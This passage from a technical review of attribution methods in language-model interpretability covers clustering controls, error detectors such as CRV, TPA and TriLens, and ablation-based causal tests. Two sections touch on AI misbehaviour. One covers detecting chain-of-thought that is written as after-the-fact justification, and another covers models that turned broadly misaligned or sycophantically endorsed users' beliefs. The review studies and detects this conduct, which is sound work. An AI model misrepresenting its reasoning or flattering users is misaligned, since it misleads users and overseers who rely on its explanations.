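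**Matching on the output token.** The most direct control is to compare only predictions of the same token, or score a fixed pair of candidate tokens for every response. If clusters still appear, the choice of token can't have caused them. Franco and colleagues' name sentences come close to this control, because the same name mover relied on different cues for a name depending on the order of the two names. The position variants of entity binding are also a fairly good control, because they share a template and a vocabulary of objects, so neither the topic nor the answer reveals the position. DCD-Cluster still separated the three pairs of positions that didn't transfer in either direction. For long responses, matching is practical only at selected tokens, such as the final answer. An alternative is to check how well the output token alone predicts a response's cluster, since the attribution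 scores add little if it does so almost perfectly.

**Held-out prompts.** A recurring computation should also appear in prompts that weren't used to form the clusters. Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness on held-out examples, but drew these from the same templates as the rest and left open how best to assign a new example to a cluster. Cho and colleagues cluster the answers to each question separately, so their results concern variation within a question, not recurrence across prompts. Their vectors also keep prompt positions separate, and a given position means something different in each prompt, so comparing prompts would first require summing each feature's entries over all positions. A demanding test would then form clusters on one set of prompts, assign differently worded prompts to the nearest cluster centre, and check whether turning off that cluster's main components has the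 predicted effect.

Shuffling the profiles shows how much apparent structure a clustering method finds when there is none. One permutes each component's scores among the responses, independently of the other components. Each component keeps its distribution of scores, but the combinations that would identify a shared computation disappear. If the shuffled data have silhouette scores similar to those of the original data, the original clusters are not evidence of such combinations. To rule out the predicted token as an explanation for the clusters, one can shuffle only among responses that predict the same token. The DCD-Cluster experiments use a different control, random groups, which keeps the profiles intact and tests whether the grouping affects the circuits. None of the three 2026 methods reports a test with shuffled profiles.

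**Other cluster counts.** Groups that appear at only one value of $k$ are probably artefacts of that value. For the question about the song, Cho and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1, which increased the number of clusters from three to nine. The finer clusters largely subdivided the coarser ones. For example, the overlap in top 100 features between the cluster of groups and the two clusters that replaced it was 0.79 and 0.65, whereas most pairs of clusters at the same setting shared less than half. This is one hand-picked example. *ADAG* compares the overall quality of 16 and 64 clusters but doesn't test whether the same neurons stay together. A more general test would count how many pairs of responses that share a cluster at a high value of $k$ still share one at a lower value. If a computation changes gradually, as entity binding does with position, many pairs near a boundary will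 fail this test at any $k$, and a plot of similarity against position describes the data better than a set of clusters.

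## Telling correct from faulty responses by their internal traces

If a model computes wrong answers differently from right ones, its internal traces might reveal an error before anyone checks the answer. To test this, researchers usually collect responses from a model, label each response or reasoning step as correct or faulty, and reduce its trace to a fixed number of summary statistics. They then train a classifier on part of the labelled data and test it on the rest. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used probe trajectories as the traces, while most of the studies below use contributions.

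Unlike clustering, this approach relies on labels, so the classifier will use any difference between the two groups, whether or not it relates to how the model made the error. Its score also means little unless compared with signals that take less computation. The model already computes an output probability for every token, and a probe on raw activations needs one forward pass and no attribution. If either predicts errors just as well, attribution isn't worth the extra computation for this purpose.

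### Checking a single reasoning step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a classifier for single steps of a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), replaces the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and builds an attribution graph at the last token of each step. It keeps the nodes and edges that account for a set share of the influence on the output, such as 80%. Since the graphs differ in size, it describes each one by the same list of summary statistics:

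- For the graph as a whole, the number of active learned features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the top token, and the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
- For the nodes, the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the activations, the average influence, and the number of active features in each layer.
- For the connections, the edge weights, the density (the share of possible edges that are present), how central the main hubs are, the number of separate pieces, and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

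A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, turns this list into a score for the step.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. For the expressions, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded every step after a solution's first error, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number.

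The table gives the AUROC in percent for each task.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV trained on Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best score from output probabilities or logits | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best probe on raw activations | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |

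When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested CRV on the same task, it beat every baseline. It transferred poorly between expressions and word problems, where two of the four scores were below the 50% expected from guessing. A pattern that accompanies errors in one kind of problem may therefore be absent or reversed in another. A single classifier trained on all three tasks did almost as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and word problems, but scored about 11 points lower on Boolean expressions.

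Even on arithmetic, CRV would produce many false alarms in use, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were incorrect. To catch 95% of the errors, it also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 errors and 3,660 correct steps. The Boolean score is less certain than the others, since only about 50 of the Boolean test steps contained errors.

Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to correct the model in two cases. In the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the warning to a learned feature that was very active in the last layer and that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added the remaining 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and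 the model changed its answer from −42 to the correct −41. These cases show that a warning can lead to a correction, but not how often it would.

### Difficulty, length and weak baselines

A classifier can score well by recognising hard problems. Llama's final answer was wrong on 5% of arithmetic problems with three operators and 47% of those with ten. The dataset has equal numbers of problems with three, five, seven and ten operators, so ranking problems by operator count would predict wrong final answers with an AUROC of about 75%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the scores for single steps, but it shows how much a classifier could gain from difficulty without detecting anything about a particular error.

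Zhao and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by scoring CRV separately on problems with five, seven and ten operators. CRV kept its lead at every size, so the number of operators can't explain the whole result. But they didn't hold length fixed, and one of their statistics, the total number of active features, is probably close to a measure of length. The transcoders keep at most 128 features per layer at each position, so this total should grow almost in proportion to the length of the text so far. On word problems, it was one of the statistics that differed clearly between correct and incorrect steps.

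Another experiment took the graph from the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The AUROC was still 86.0% on arithmetic and 70.3% on word problems. For word problems, using the completed step didn't improve the AUROC. The earlier graph may reflect how the model is preparing the next step, or only that a hard step is coming. On both kinds of expression, using the completed step raised the AUROC by about 7 points, which is better evidence that the trace reflects the error itself.

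The comparison with raw activations is also weaker than the table suggests. The probes did little better than guessing, and on two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, before any attention head or MLP had processed the text. The only information available to a probe at that layer is which tokens the step contains. Probes have detected errors much better in other tasks, so a different probe might have narrowed the gap.

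Most of CRV's success doesn't depend on the shape of the graph. Removing the connection statistics lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3%. Some of the node statistics are plain activations, which can be recorded without computing attributions. A classifier trained on these activations alone would show how much the attributions add.

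### Answers based on retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation systems retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect responses that contradict or go beyond those documents. It divides each token's output probability among seven sources: the user's question, the documents, the response so far, the current token, the MLPs, the initial embedding and the final normalisation.

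Their method reads a probability for the chosen token $y$ from the residual stream $h$ at each stage,

$$\Phi(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(hW_U)_y,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. A block's contribution is the change in $\Phi$ when the model adds that block's output. Suppose a one-layer model has a $\Phi$ of 0.01 at the embedding, 0.21 after attention and 0.51 after the MLP, and then gives the token a final probability of 0.90. The contributions are 0.01, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.39, with the last going to the normalisation. They add up exactly to the output probability.

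The attention layer's 0.20 still has to be divided among its heads and then among the tokens they read. If head $h$ contributes $\Delta z_h$ to the logit, its share is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta z_h}}{\sum_j e^{\Delta z_j}}.$$

Two heads that contribute 1 and −1 get shares of 88% and 12%. The method then splits each head's share by its attention weights. If these heads give 75% and 25% of their attention to the documents, the documents receive 0.20 × (0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.25), or about 0.14.

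These contributions are useful classifier inputs but only a rough guide to what each part did. The head that lowered the logit still gets a positive share of the probability, and a large attention weight counts even if the vector it moves is tiny. $\Phi$ also skips the final normalisation, so the normalisation's contribution is the difference between this reading and the true probability. That difference depends partly on the overall size of the stream.

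Lu and colleagues average the seven values separately for each of 18 parts of speech, because a model can write "the" from general knowledge but should take a name from the documents. This produces 126 statistics per response. When they averaged over all tokens instead, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 1.8–4.6% on RAGTruth, the larger of their two benchmarks.

On RAGTruth, TPA's AUROC ranged from 78.7% to 91.0% across five models. The best comparison is with Novo, a method based on the lengths of attention heads' outputs, which take much less computation. TPA scored 2–7 points higher than Novo on four of the models and half a point lower on Llama 3 8B. The results on the other benchmark, Dolly, are harder to interpret because the table lists an impossible AUROC of −0.9% for one baseline.

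Since the seven values add up to the output probability, the classifier also receives that probability, averaged by part of speech. The main comparisons don't include a classifier trained only on these 18 averages, so we can't tell how much of the score comes from dividing the probability among sources. The patterns also vary between models. When the normalisation contributed a lot to numbers, it was a sign of an unsupported response in Llama 2 7B but of a supported one in Llama 2 13B.

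Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, used the shape of attribution graphs instead. Llama 3 8B answered questions that require combining facts from several passages, and another model judged the answers. For each of three datasets, they compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers using six statistics:

- the length of the longest path
- the average number of edges per node
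- the density
- the share of three-node groups with no edges
- the share of three-node groups in which two nodes feed the third
- the importance of the largest hub.

Correct answers had deeper, denser graphs that depended less on a single hub. A neural network trained on the graphs judged correctness 11.5% more accurately on average than the model did when asked whether its own answer was correct. The comparison is weak because it included neither the probability of the original answer nor a probe.

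The graph statistics can also vary with response length. A graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges has a density of 0.10, while one with 200 nodes and 2,000 edges has a density of 0.05, although both average the same number of edges per node. If the model's incorrect answers tend to be longer, their graphs will tend to be sparser for that reason alone.

The amount of attribution that goes to the documents can't serve as a general measure of correctness, because errors can come with too little of it or too much. In TPA, unsupported responses tended to have small contributions from the documents to nouns. But when Guo and colleagues mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, the incorrect answers relied too much on the retrieved text and too little on the question. A response that copies from an irrelevant passage is faithful to its documents but still wrong.

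Guo and colleagues also changed the model's attention to test their explanation. In the lower layers, they increased attention among the question's tokens and reduced attention to the documents. In the upper layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated answer. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They compared the modified model only with the unmodified one, so other changes to its attention might have helped as much.

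### Measuring uncertainty instead

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, don't compute contributions at all. At each layer, they convert the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream into probabilities over the vocabulary, using the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. They then record only the entropy of each:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The entropy is the same whichever token has the higher probability, so it doesn't show whether a block supported the token the model wrote. The normalisation also removes the overall size of each vector. TriLens therefore measures how definite a block's output looks, not how much the block contributed.

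The classifier needs three numbers per layer, or 84 for a 28-layer model. Yang and colleagues tested it on three models and four question-answering datasets. The table shows the average AUROC over the twelve combinations.

| Signal | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| TriLens | 91 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier on raw activations | 77 |
| Length-normalised output entropy | 68 |
| Perplexity, based on the output probabilities | 63 |

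TriLens had the highest score in eleven of the twelve cases. It still averaged 84.8% when trained on one dataset and tested on another, compared with 67.8% for SAPLMA. TriLens transferred much better than CRV. However, all four datasets involve answering questions, so they may have more in common than Boolean expressions and word problems do.

Measuring parts of the model separately also helped, even without attribution. A simple linear classifier averaged 81.4% using the entropy of the residual stream alone, and 87.8% with the attention and MLP outputs added. Some information about errors is therefore easier to find in individual parts of the model than in their running sum.

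For two of the datasets, Yang and colleagues used the labels that came with the data, so the model under test may not have written the answers it processed. A model could become uncertain when it reads someone else's false answer, and a detector that recognises this uncertainty might work less well on the model's own confident mistakes. TriLens is still a demanding baseline for attribution methods. No study seems to have compared its entropies with contributions on the same responses.

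### Reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A chain of thought can lead to a correct answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. For example, the model might settle on an answer early and then write a justification. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this with CIE-Scorer, a method that compares the written steps with attribution graphs.

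1. Select a few tokens in each sentence at which the model was uncertain and where changing the token would alter the sentence or what follows.
2. Build a small attribution graph for each sentence from those tokens, and use a neural network to compress it into a vector.
3. Make another vector for each sentence by averaging the model's hidden states at an intermediate layer.
4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one from each set of vectors, and measure the distance between the graphs. The distance grows when matching sentences have different vectors or different links to other sentences.

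Training uses the labels to make this distance small for faithful reasoning and larger than a margin $m$ for unfaithful reasoning. With $m = 1$, a distance of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.3 if the reasoning is faithful and 0.7 if it isn't. A large distance therefore partly reflects what the networks have learned to produce for examples labelled unfaithful, so it doesn't directly measure a mismatch inside the model.

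On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, CIE-Scorer was 69–78% accurate across four datasets, compared with 53–74% for a language model that judged the written reasoning. CRV ran out of memory on two datasets. On the other two, CIE-Scorer was 10 and 14 points more accurate than CRV, and across all four it needed about half the memory. It transferred poorly to and from AQuA, the mathematics dataset.

These comparisons may not be entirely fair. On TruthfulQA, one of the four datasets, the accuracies of all the methods that don't use circuits correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 90, but CRV's 68.0% and CIE-Scorer's 78.0% don't. This suggests that Shen and colleagues tested the circuit methods on a different set of examples. They also didn't include a probe on the hidden states, although CIE-Scorer uses those states.

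Nobody knows what the model's true reasoning was. People assigned the labels using criteria for unfaithful reasoning, such as signs of after-the-fact justification. A classifier that reproduces those labels may have learned only which texts look unfaithful to people. Showing that it detects a real mismatch between stated and actual reasoning would require examples in which the cause of the answer is known, perhaps because the researchers planted a hint that the model used but didn't mention.

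### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Comparing good and bad responses to the same prompt is the most direct way to rule out the effects of topic and difficulty. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) does this to find learned features behind unwanted behaviour. It doesn't test whether attributions can classify new responses, but it shows what a better-controlled comparison might look like.

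For a learned feature with direction $d$, they estimate how much harder the response would be to predict if the feature had its average value at a prompt token:

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d\big).$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector at that token, $\bar a$ is the average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the response's loss, which is its negative log-probability. Suppose a feature is 2 above its average. If $g \cdot d$ is −0.2 for the bad response and +0.1 for the good one, its attributions are 0.4 and −0.2. The difference of 0.6 means the feature makes the bad response more likely relative to the good one. The method averages such differences over the prompt's tokens and many pairs of responses.

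Both responses follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. Attribution therefore provides information at these positions that raw activations can't.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and then behaved badly in other areas, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of responses for the first model and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and steered with each one, suppressing it in the faulty model or adding it to a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the results.

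For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the faulty model and the well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Many of the effects exceeded the typical range for random features.

In both experiments, adding the same feature had the largest effect of any feature tested, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. The feature was most active on heated political writing, and strengthening it made the model's responses provocative and aggressive. It may therefore control an extreme tone that the grader counted as bad behaviour in both cases, rather than anything specific to either fault.

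Among the six studies, only this one holds the prompt fixed. The table lists the controls in each study's main experiments.

| Study | Topic | Difficulty | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Separate results for each task | Separate arithmetic results by number of operators | None |
| Lu and colleagues | None within a benchmark | None | Averages over tokens |
| Guo and colleagues | Separate results for each dataset | None | None |
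| Yang and colleagues | Tests on other datasets | None | In one baseline only |
| Shen and colleagues | Tests on other datasets | None | None |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Same prompt | Same prompt | None |

Averaging over tokens only partly controls for length, because the prompt's direct contribution can decline as a response goes on.

The evidence that attribution improves error detection is strongest for arithmetic, where CRV beat the best output score by 16 points and kept its lead at each number of operators. For answers based on documents, TPA's gain over the lengths of head outputs was usually only a few points, and Lu and colleagues report that extracting its statistics took about 20 seconds per response. The baselines in the other studies don't clearly show whether attribution helps.

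A fairer test would pair correct and faulty responses to the same prompt. One could sample many responses to each prompt, keep the prompts that produced both kinds, and pair responses of similar length. One classifier would get output probabilities, entropies and activations, and another would get the same inputs plus the attributions. The difference in their accuracy at picking the faulty response from each pair would measure what attribution adds.

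## Testing whether a high score marks a cause

A classifier can use attribution scores to predict errors even if the scored components did nothing to cause them. The argument from a high score to a cause usually has three steps:

1. The scores add up to the output.
2. A component with a large score therefore supplied a large share of the output.
3. Removing that component would therefore change the output by that share.

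For direct contributions, step 1 is arithmetic, and step 2 is true by definition if "share" means only what the attribution rule assigned. But step 3 predicts what happens in another run of the model, where later components receive different inputs. This prediction was slightly off in the worked example, because deleting the MLP also shrank the divisor, and it can fail completely in other cases.

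### Redundancy and cancellation

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 into the residual stream, and a later neuron turns this into a contribution of 3. A rule that divides credit in proportion gives each head 1.5. But the neuron might need only one of the heads, or it might need both:

| | Both heads present | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
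| Both are necessary | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are the same in both cases and wrong in both, because removing one head lowers the output by either 0 or 3, never by 1.5. If one head is enough, removing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing groups would reveal the dependence, but the 1,189 components of Qwen3-4B have $2^{1189}$ subsets, a number with 358 digits, which is too many to test.

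Suppose head A contributes 5 to the logit, and a later head B reads A's output and contributes −4. Removing A also removes B's −4, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 5. If B contributed −4 regardless of A, the logit would fall by 5, as A's score predicts. The scores are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the effect of removing A.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a real example of cancellation. One learned feature in a one-layer transformer is active mainly at line breaks in code, yet its largest positive direct inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel (one falls by 0.993 for each unit that the other rises). Attention input from surrounding code tokens activates the feature, and negative direct inputs from other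 whitespace tokens keep it from responding to those tokens. Someone who looked only at the largest inputs would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

A high score may not mark a cause even when the scores add up. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2024 that any method whose scores are complete (they add up) and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. Such a method may still do well in a given case.

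### Self-repair

Sometimes later layers make up for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in language models and described it with a toy model,

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $x$ is the component's output, $u$ is the value that $x$ normally takes, and $f$ is the response of later layers. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, the output is always $u$. With $u = 2$, the component contributes 2 and the later layers contribute 0. When we set the component to zero, the later layers contribute 2 instead, and the output doesn't change.

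The same equation covers erasure, where $f = -x$ and later layers delete whatever the component wrote, so the output is 0 with or without it. In both cases, a component with a contribution of 2 has no total effect. McGrath and colleagues call these simple circuits surprisingly good models of what they observed.

The published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small includes "backup name movers", heads that copy the name when the usual name movers are disabled. Arora and colleagues compared attribution methods and found that one of these backup heads consistently ranked very low, which makes sense if it does little while the usual name movers work. Another head from the circuit ranked near the bottom when they patched components one at a time, but high under several methods that change many components at once. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, though they don't test it.

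Later papers on the subject include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Kamath and colleagues' name-copying experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggested that other heads compensate.

One can measure self-repair by removing a component twice, first with all later components frozen and then with them free to respond. If the logit falls by 2 in the first run and by 0.5 in the second, later components restored 1.5. Freezing the final normalization divisor in both runs keeps its change from being mistaken for repair.

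### What to put in place of a component

Removing a component means replacing its output, and the result depends on the replacement. For example, a head might write 6 in the answer's direction on the current prompt, 4 on average over many prompts, and 5 on a similar prompt with a different answer.

- Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0, a change of 6.
- Mean ablation replaces it with 4, a change of 2.
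- Counterfactual ablation uses the value from the other prompt, a change of 1.

Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the head's output, which later layers have received throughout training. The model may then fail because its activations are unlike any that occurred in training, rather than because it lacks the information the head carried on this prompt.

The mean can be just as unusual. If a head writes +3 for one name and −3 for another, its mean is 0, a value it never writes. Mean ablation also leaves in place whatever the averaged prompts have in common, as in the tests on subject-verb agreement.

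Counterfactual ablation uses replacement values that the model produced, but the model may never have produced them in combination. For example, some heads might carry "Alice" while others carry "Bob". The method also misses anything the two prompts share, so a head that recognises the type of task could seem irrelevant.

Arora and colleagues found that gradient methods that worked well with counterfactual ablation lost much of their advantage with zero ablation. The baseline also changed. When they replaced every component, the right answer still beat its rival about half the time with zeros, but almost never with counterfactual values, because those come from a prompt that favours the rival.

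A restoration test keeps the selected components and replaces everything else. It tests whether those components are sufficient, while removing them tests whether they are necessary. In the earlier table, if one head is enough, restoring head A alone brings back the full 3, although removing A alone has no effect. If both heads are necessary, restoring A alone brings back nothing, and removing it alone loses the full 3. Arora and colleagues trained a separate ranking for each test, and each ranking did better on the test it was trained for. Restoration can put the model in an even stranger state than removal, because nearly all of the network is processing one prompt while a few components process another.

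Steering strengthens or weakens a component instead of replacing it. This can show that a learned feature can change the output, but a feature that was inactive in the original response may also change it. Strong steering can push activations beyond their usual range, which might be why Cho and colleagues' full-strength steering moved the logits the wrong way on exam questions, and why Dupre la Tour and Mossing's strongest feature produced an extreme tone. Using strengths that occur in ordinary text and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same length makes the result easier to interpret.

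### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. One of its tracks tests whether an attribution method can find the parts of a model responsible for a task. These parts are either nodes (attention heads, MLPs and the input) or the edges between them. The track covers twelve combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the name task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions, and two sets of science exam questions.

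Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. The attribution method ranks the parts, and the benchmark keeps the top $k$ and replaces the rest with their counterfactual values. If $D_k$ is the right answer's logit minus the counterfactual answer's logit, the faithfulness is

$$F(k) = \frac{D_k - D_0}{D_{\text{all}} - D_0},$$

averaged over the prompts. For example, the full model might prefer the right answer by 4 and the fully replaced model by −2. A circuit that prefers it by 2.5 then has a faithfulness of (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75.

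The main measure, CPR (circuit performance ratio), is the area under the curve of faithfulness plotted against the share of parts kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. Arora and colleagues point out two problems with CPR.

The first is that faithfulness has no upper limit. If the circuit in the example left out a head that suppresses the right answer, its preference might rise to 10 and its faithfulness to 2. This raises the circuit's CPR, even though its preference is now further from the model's than before.

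CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. Those with less than 1% of the parts account for under 1% of the area, while those with 10–100% account for 90%. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness. They count how often the right answer beats the counterfactual one and average this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that the ranges 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100% of the parts have equal weight. Beating the counterfactual answer by a larger margin doesn't increase the score.

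### Gradients and learned masks

A mask assigns each component a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps its own output and 0 replaces it. Instead of deriving scores from a formula, one can learn which mask preserves the behaviour. Older methods do this with a penalty on the number of components kept, and need a new run for every circuit size. Matryoshka Attribution learns one ranking for all sizes:

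1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Pick a pair of prompts and a random number of components to keep, $k$.
3. Turn the scores into weights $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and choose $c$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the model with each component's output set to $\alpha_i$ times what it computes plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its counterfactual output.
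5. Adjust the scores to increase the right answer's lead, and repeat from step 2.

Components that matter together can gain score together, since the method changes all of them at once. The table shows averages for nodes on the benchmark's validation set. (The CPR averages for the two one-at-a-time tests come from the twelve individual results.)

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring components one at a time | 0.28 | 0.06 |
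| Removing components one at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The simple gradient is poor at identifying which nodes matter, but using ten integration steps makes it competitive with tests that need far more computation. Patching components one at a time took 63,000–144,000 forward passes per task, compared with 1,000–10,000 backward passes for ten-step integrated gradients and 500 for Matryoshka. Restoring single components did little better than a random ranking, which we would expect if most of these tasks need several components at once, as in the second row of the earlier table.

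Matryoshka's lead depends heavily on the measure. It beat integrated gradients by 0.76 on CPR but by only 0.01 on compactness. For edges, its average CPR was 6.59, against 1.61 for integrated gradients, but its compactness was lower, at about 0.83 against 0.94. A CPR of 6.59 means the circuits favored the right answer by a much larger logit difference than the full model did. Matryoshka trains on the same logit difference that CPR rewards, so its training favors such circuits.

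Another experiment by Arora and colleagues supports this reading. On ten tasks, they compared training on the logit difference with training on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Average CPR was 1.67 with the logit difference and 0.98 with KL divergence, the latter close to what a circuit that matches the model would get. Compactness was 0.52 with both. Much of the extra CPR therefore seems to come from exaggerating the behaviour.

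The ranking methods mostly gave similar rankings for attention heads but different ones for MLPs, so a large MLP entry in a profile probably needs more checking than a large head entry. Matryoshka can help with this, but it gives each component one score for a whole dataset rather than one for each token, so it is better for testing a group of similar predictions than for tracing a single response.

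### Contributions that make predictions worse

A contribution can have a real effect and still make the model's predictions worse. A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are connections to represent, so some connections exist only as a side effect of fitting others into the same space. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights and looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, learned features and logits.

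The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" at the end of the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest direct weight from "IN" is towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Every time this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities:

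$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and the variance gives each token its probability as a weight. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If the token's probability is 0.001, the variance is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller, although the contribution is the same. The effectiveness of "utions" was around a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second.

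The other property, helpfulness, is how much removing the weight raises the model's loss on average. Interference weights have a helpfulness of zero or less. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

Turner and colleagues did not find a sparse description of the useful part. In a larger sample, they found that 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still more than twice as many weights as the original model has parameters. They suspect a different set of units would give a sparser result.

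A component in an attribution profile can therefore recur and pass an ablation test without being part of a useful computation. One can check by measuring whether removing it makes correct answers less likely across many prompts. Doing this for every connection takes a lot of compute even in a tiny model, but it is practical for the few components in a recurring profile. It is still unclear whether large models have a similar mixture of helpful and harmful weights, since the study covers only one layer and a model without normalisation.

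### Blocking earlier reasoning at decision points

Testing causes in a long response is harder because changing an early token can change all the text after it. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) avoids this by keeping the text fixed and blocking the model's access to 16-token chunks of its own reasoning. It therefore tests chunks of text rather than model components.

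1. Find eight "pivots", positions where the model is uncertain about the next token or where its predictions differ before and after.
2. At one pivot, stop every attention head from attending to one earlier chunk, and record the new log-probabilities of all tokens.
3. Measure how far they moved along a fixed direction, which runs from the log-probabilities at the first pivot to those at the last.
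4. Multiply this movement by the pivot's weight and by a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much the block lowered the logit of the top token, then add up the results over the pivots.

Suppose there are two pivots, each with a weight of 0.5. Access to a chunk moves the predictions forward by 2 at the first pivot and backward by 1 at the second. The numbers from step 4 are 0.8 for the first pivot and 0.5 for the second. The chunk's score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.55.

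Chang tested four small reasoning models on 24 mathematics problems each. The top 5% of chunks accounted for 23–28% of the total score, so influence was concentrated but far from sparse. As a control, Chang blocked random spans of the same length at the same pivots. In a larger test of one model on 500 problems, the spans associated with a pivot had more effect than random ones on 355. Distance might explain part of this difference if the associated spans tend to be closer to the pivot, so a control matched for distance would be more convincing.

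The rankings correlated moderately with a gradient method (0.53) and hardly at all with activation patching (0.04). Which chunks seem to have mattered therefore depends on the test, though this need not mean that either method is wrong, because they intervene in different ways. The rankings also depend on the number of pivots. Using four instead of eight produced rankings that had a correlation of only 0.34 with the originals.

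Redundancy affects this method as well, because blocking a chunk at a pivot doesn't remove what other positions have already copied from it. If the model calculates 42 in one chunk and repeats it in the next, blocking the first chunk may have no effect. The direction in step 3 is also hard to interpret, since the log-probabilities at two distant positions differ partly because different words come next.

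Chang also partly altered the embeddings of the highest-scoring chunks to test whether those chunks affect the final answer. In the best setting, restricted to problems where the original result was stable, this lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by a median of 0.34 more than altering control chunks did (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.19). Chang didn't test whether the model would write a different answer.

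### Paths that belong to the substitute

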